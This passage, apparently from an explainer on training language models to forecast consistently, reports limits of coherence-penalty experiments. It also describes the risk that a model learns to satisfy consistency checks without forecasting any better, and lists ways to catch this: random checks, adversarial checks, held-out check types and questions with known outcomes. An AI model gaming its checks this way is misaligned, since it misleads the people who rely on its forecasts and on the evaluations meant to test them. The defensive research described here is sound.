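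These experiments covered only small models and simple facts, and the work has had no outside peer review. The settings that worked at 1.5 billion parameters were less reliable at seven billion, where one of four runs fell to chance on factual questions. Weakening the coherence penalty or strengthening the Brier penalty prevented this, but each change was tried in only two runs. Nobody seems to have tested a coherence penalty alone on real forecasts.

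Paleka and colleagues warn that a model could learn to satisfy the checks without forecasting any better. They suggest choosing checks at random during training and having an opponent write the ones most likely to expose the model. Some kinds of check should also stay out of training. If a model trained on negation and paraphrase improves on those but not on conditional questions, as happened with ArbitrageForecaster's untrained checks, it has probably learned to satisfy the checks rather than to forecast better. Questions with known outcomes are still needed to catch a model that is consistent but wrong.
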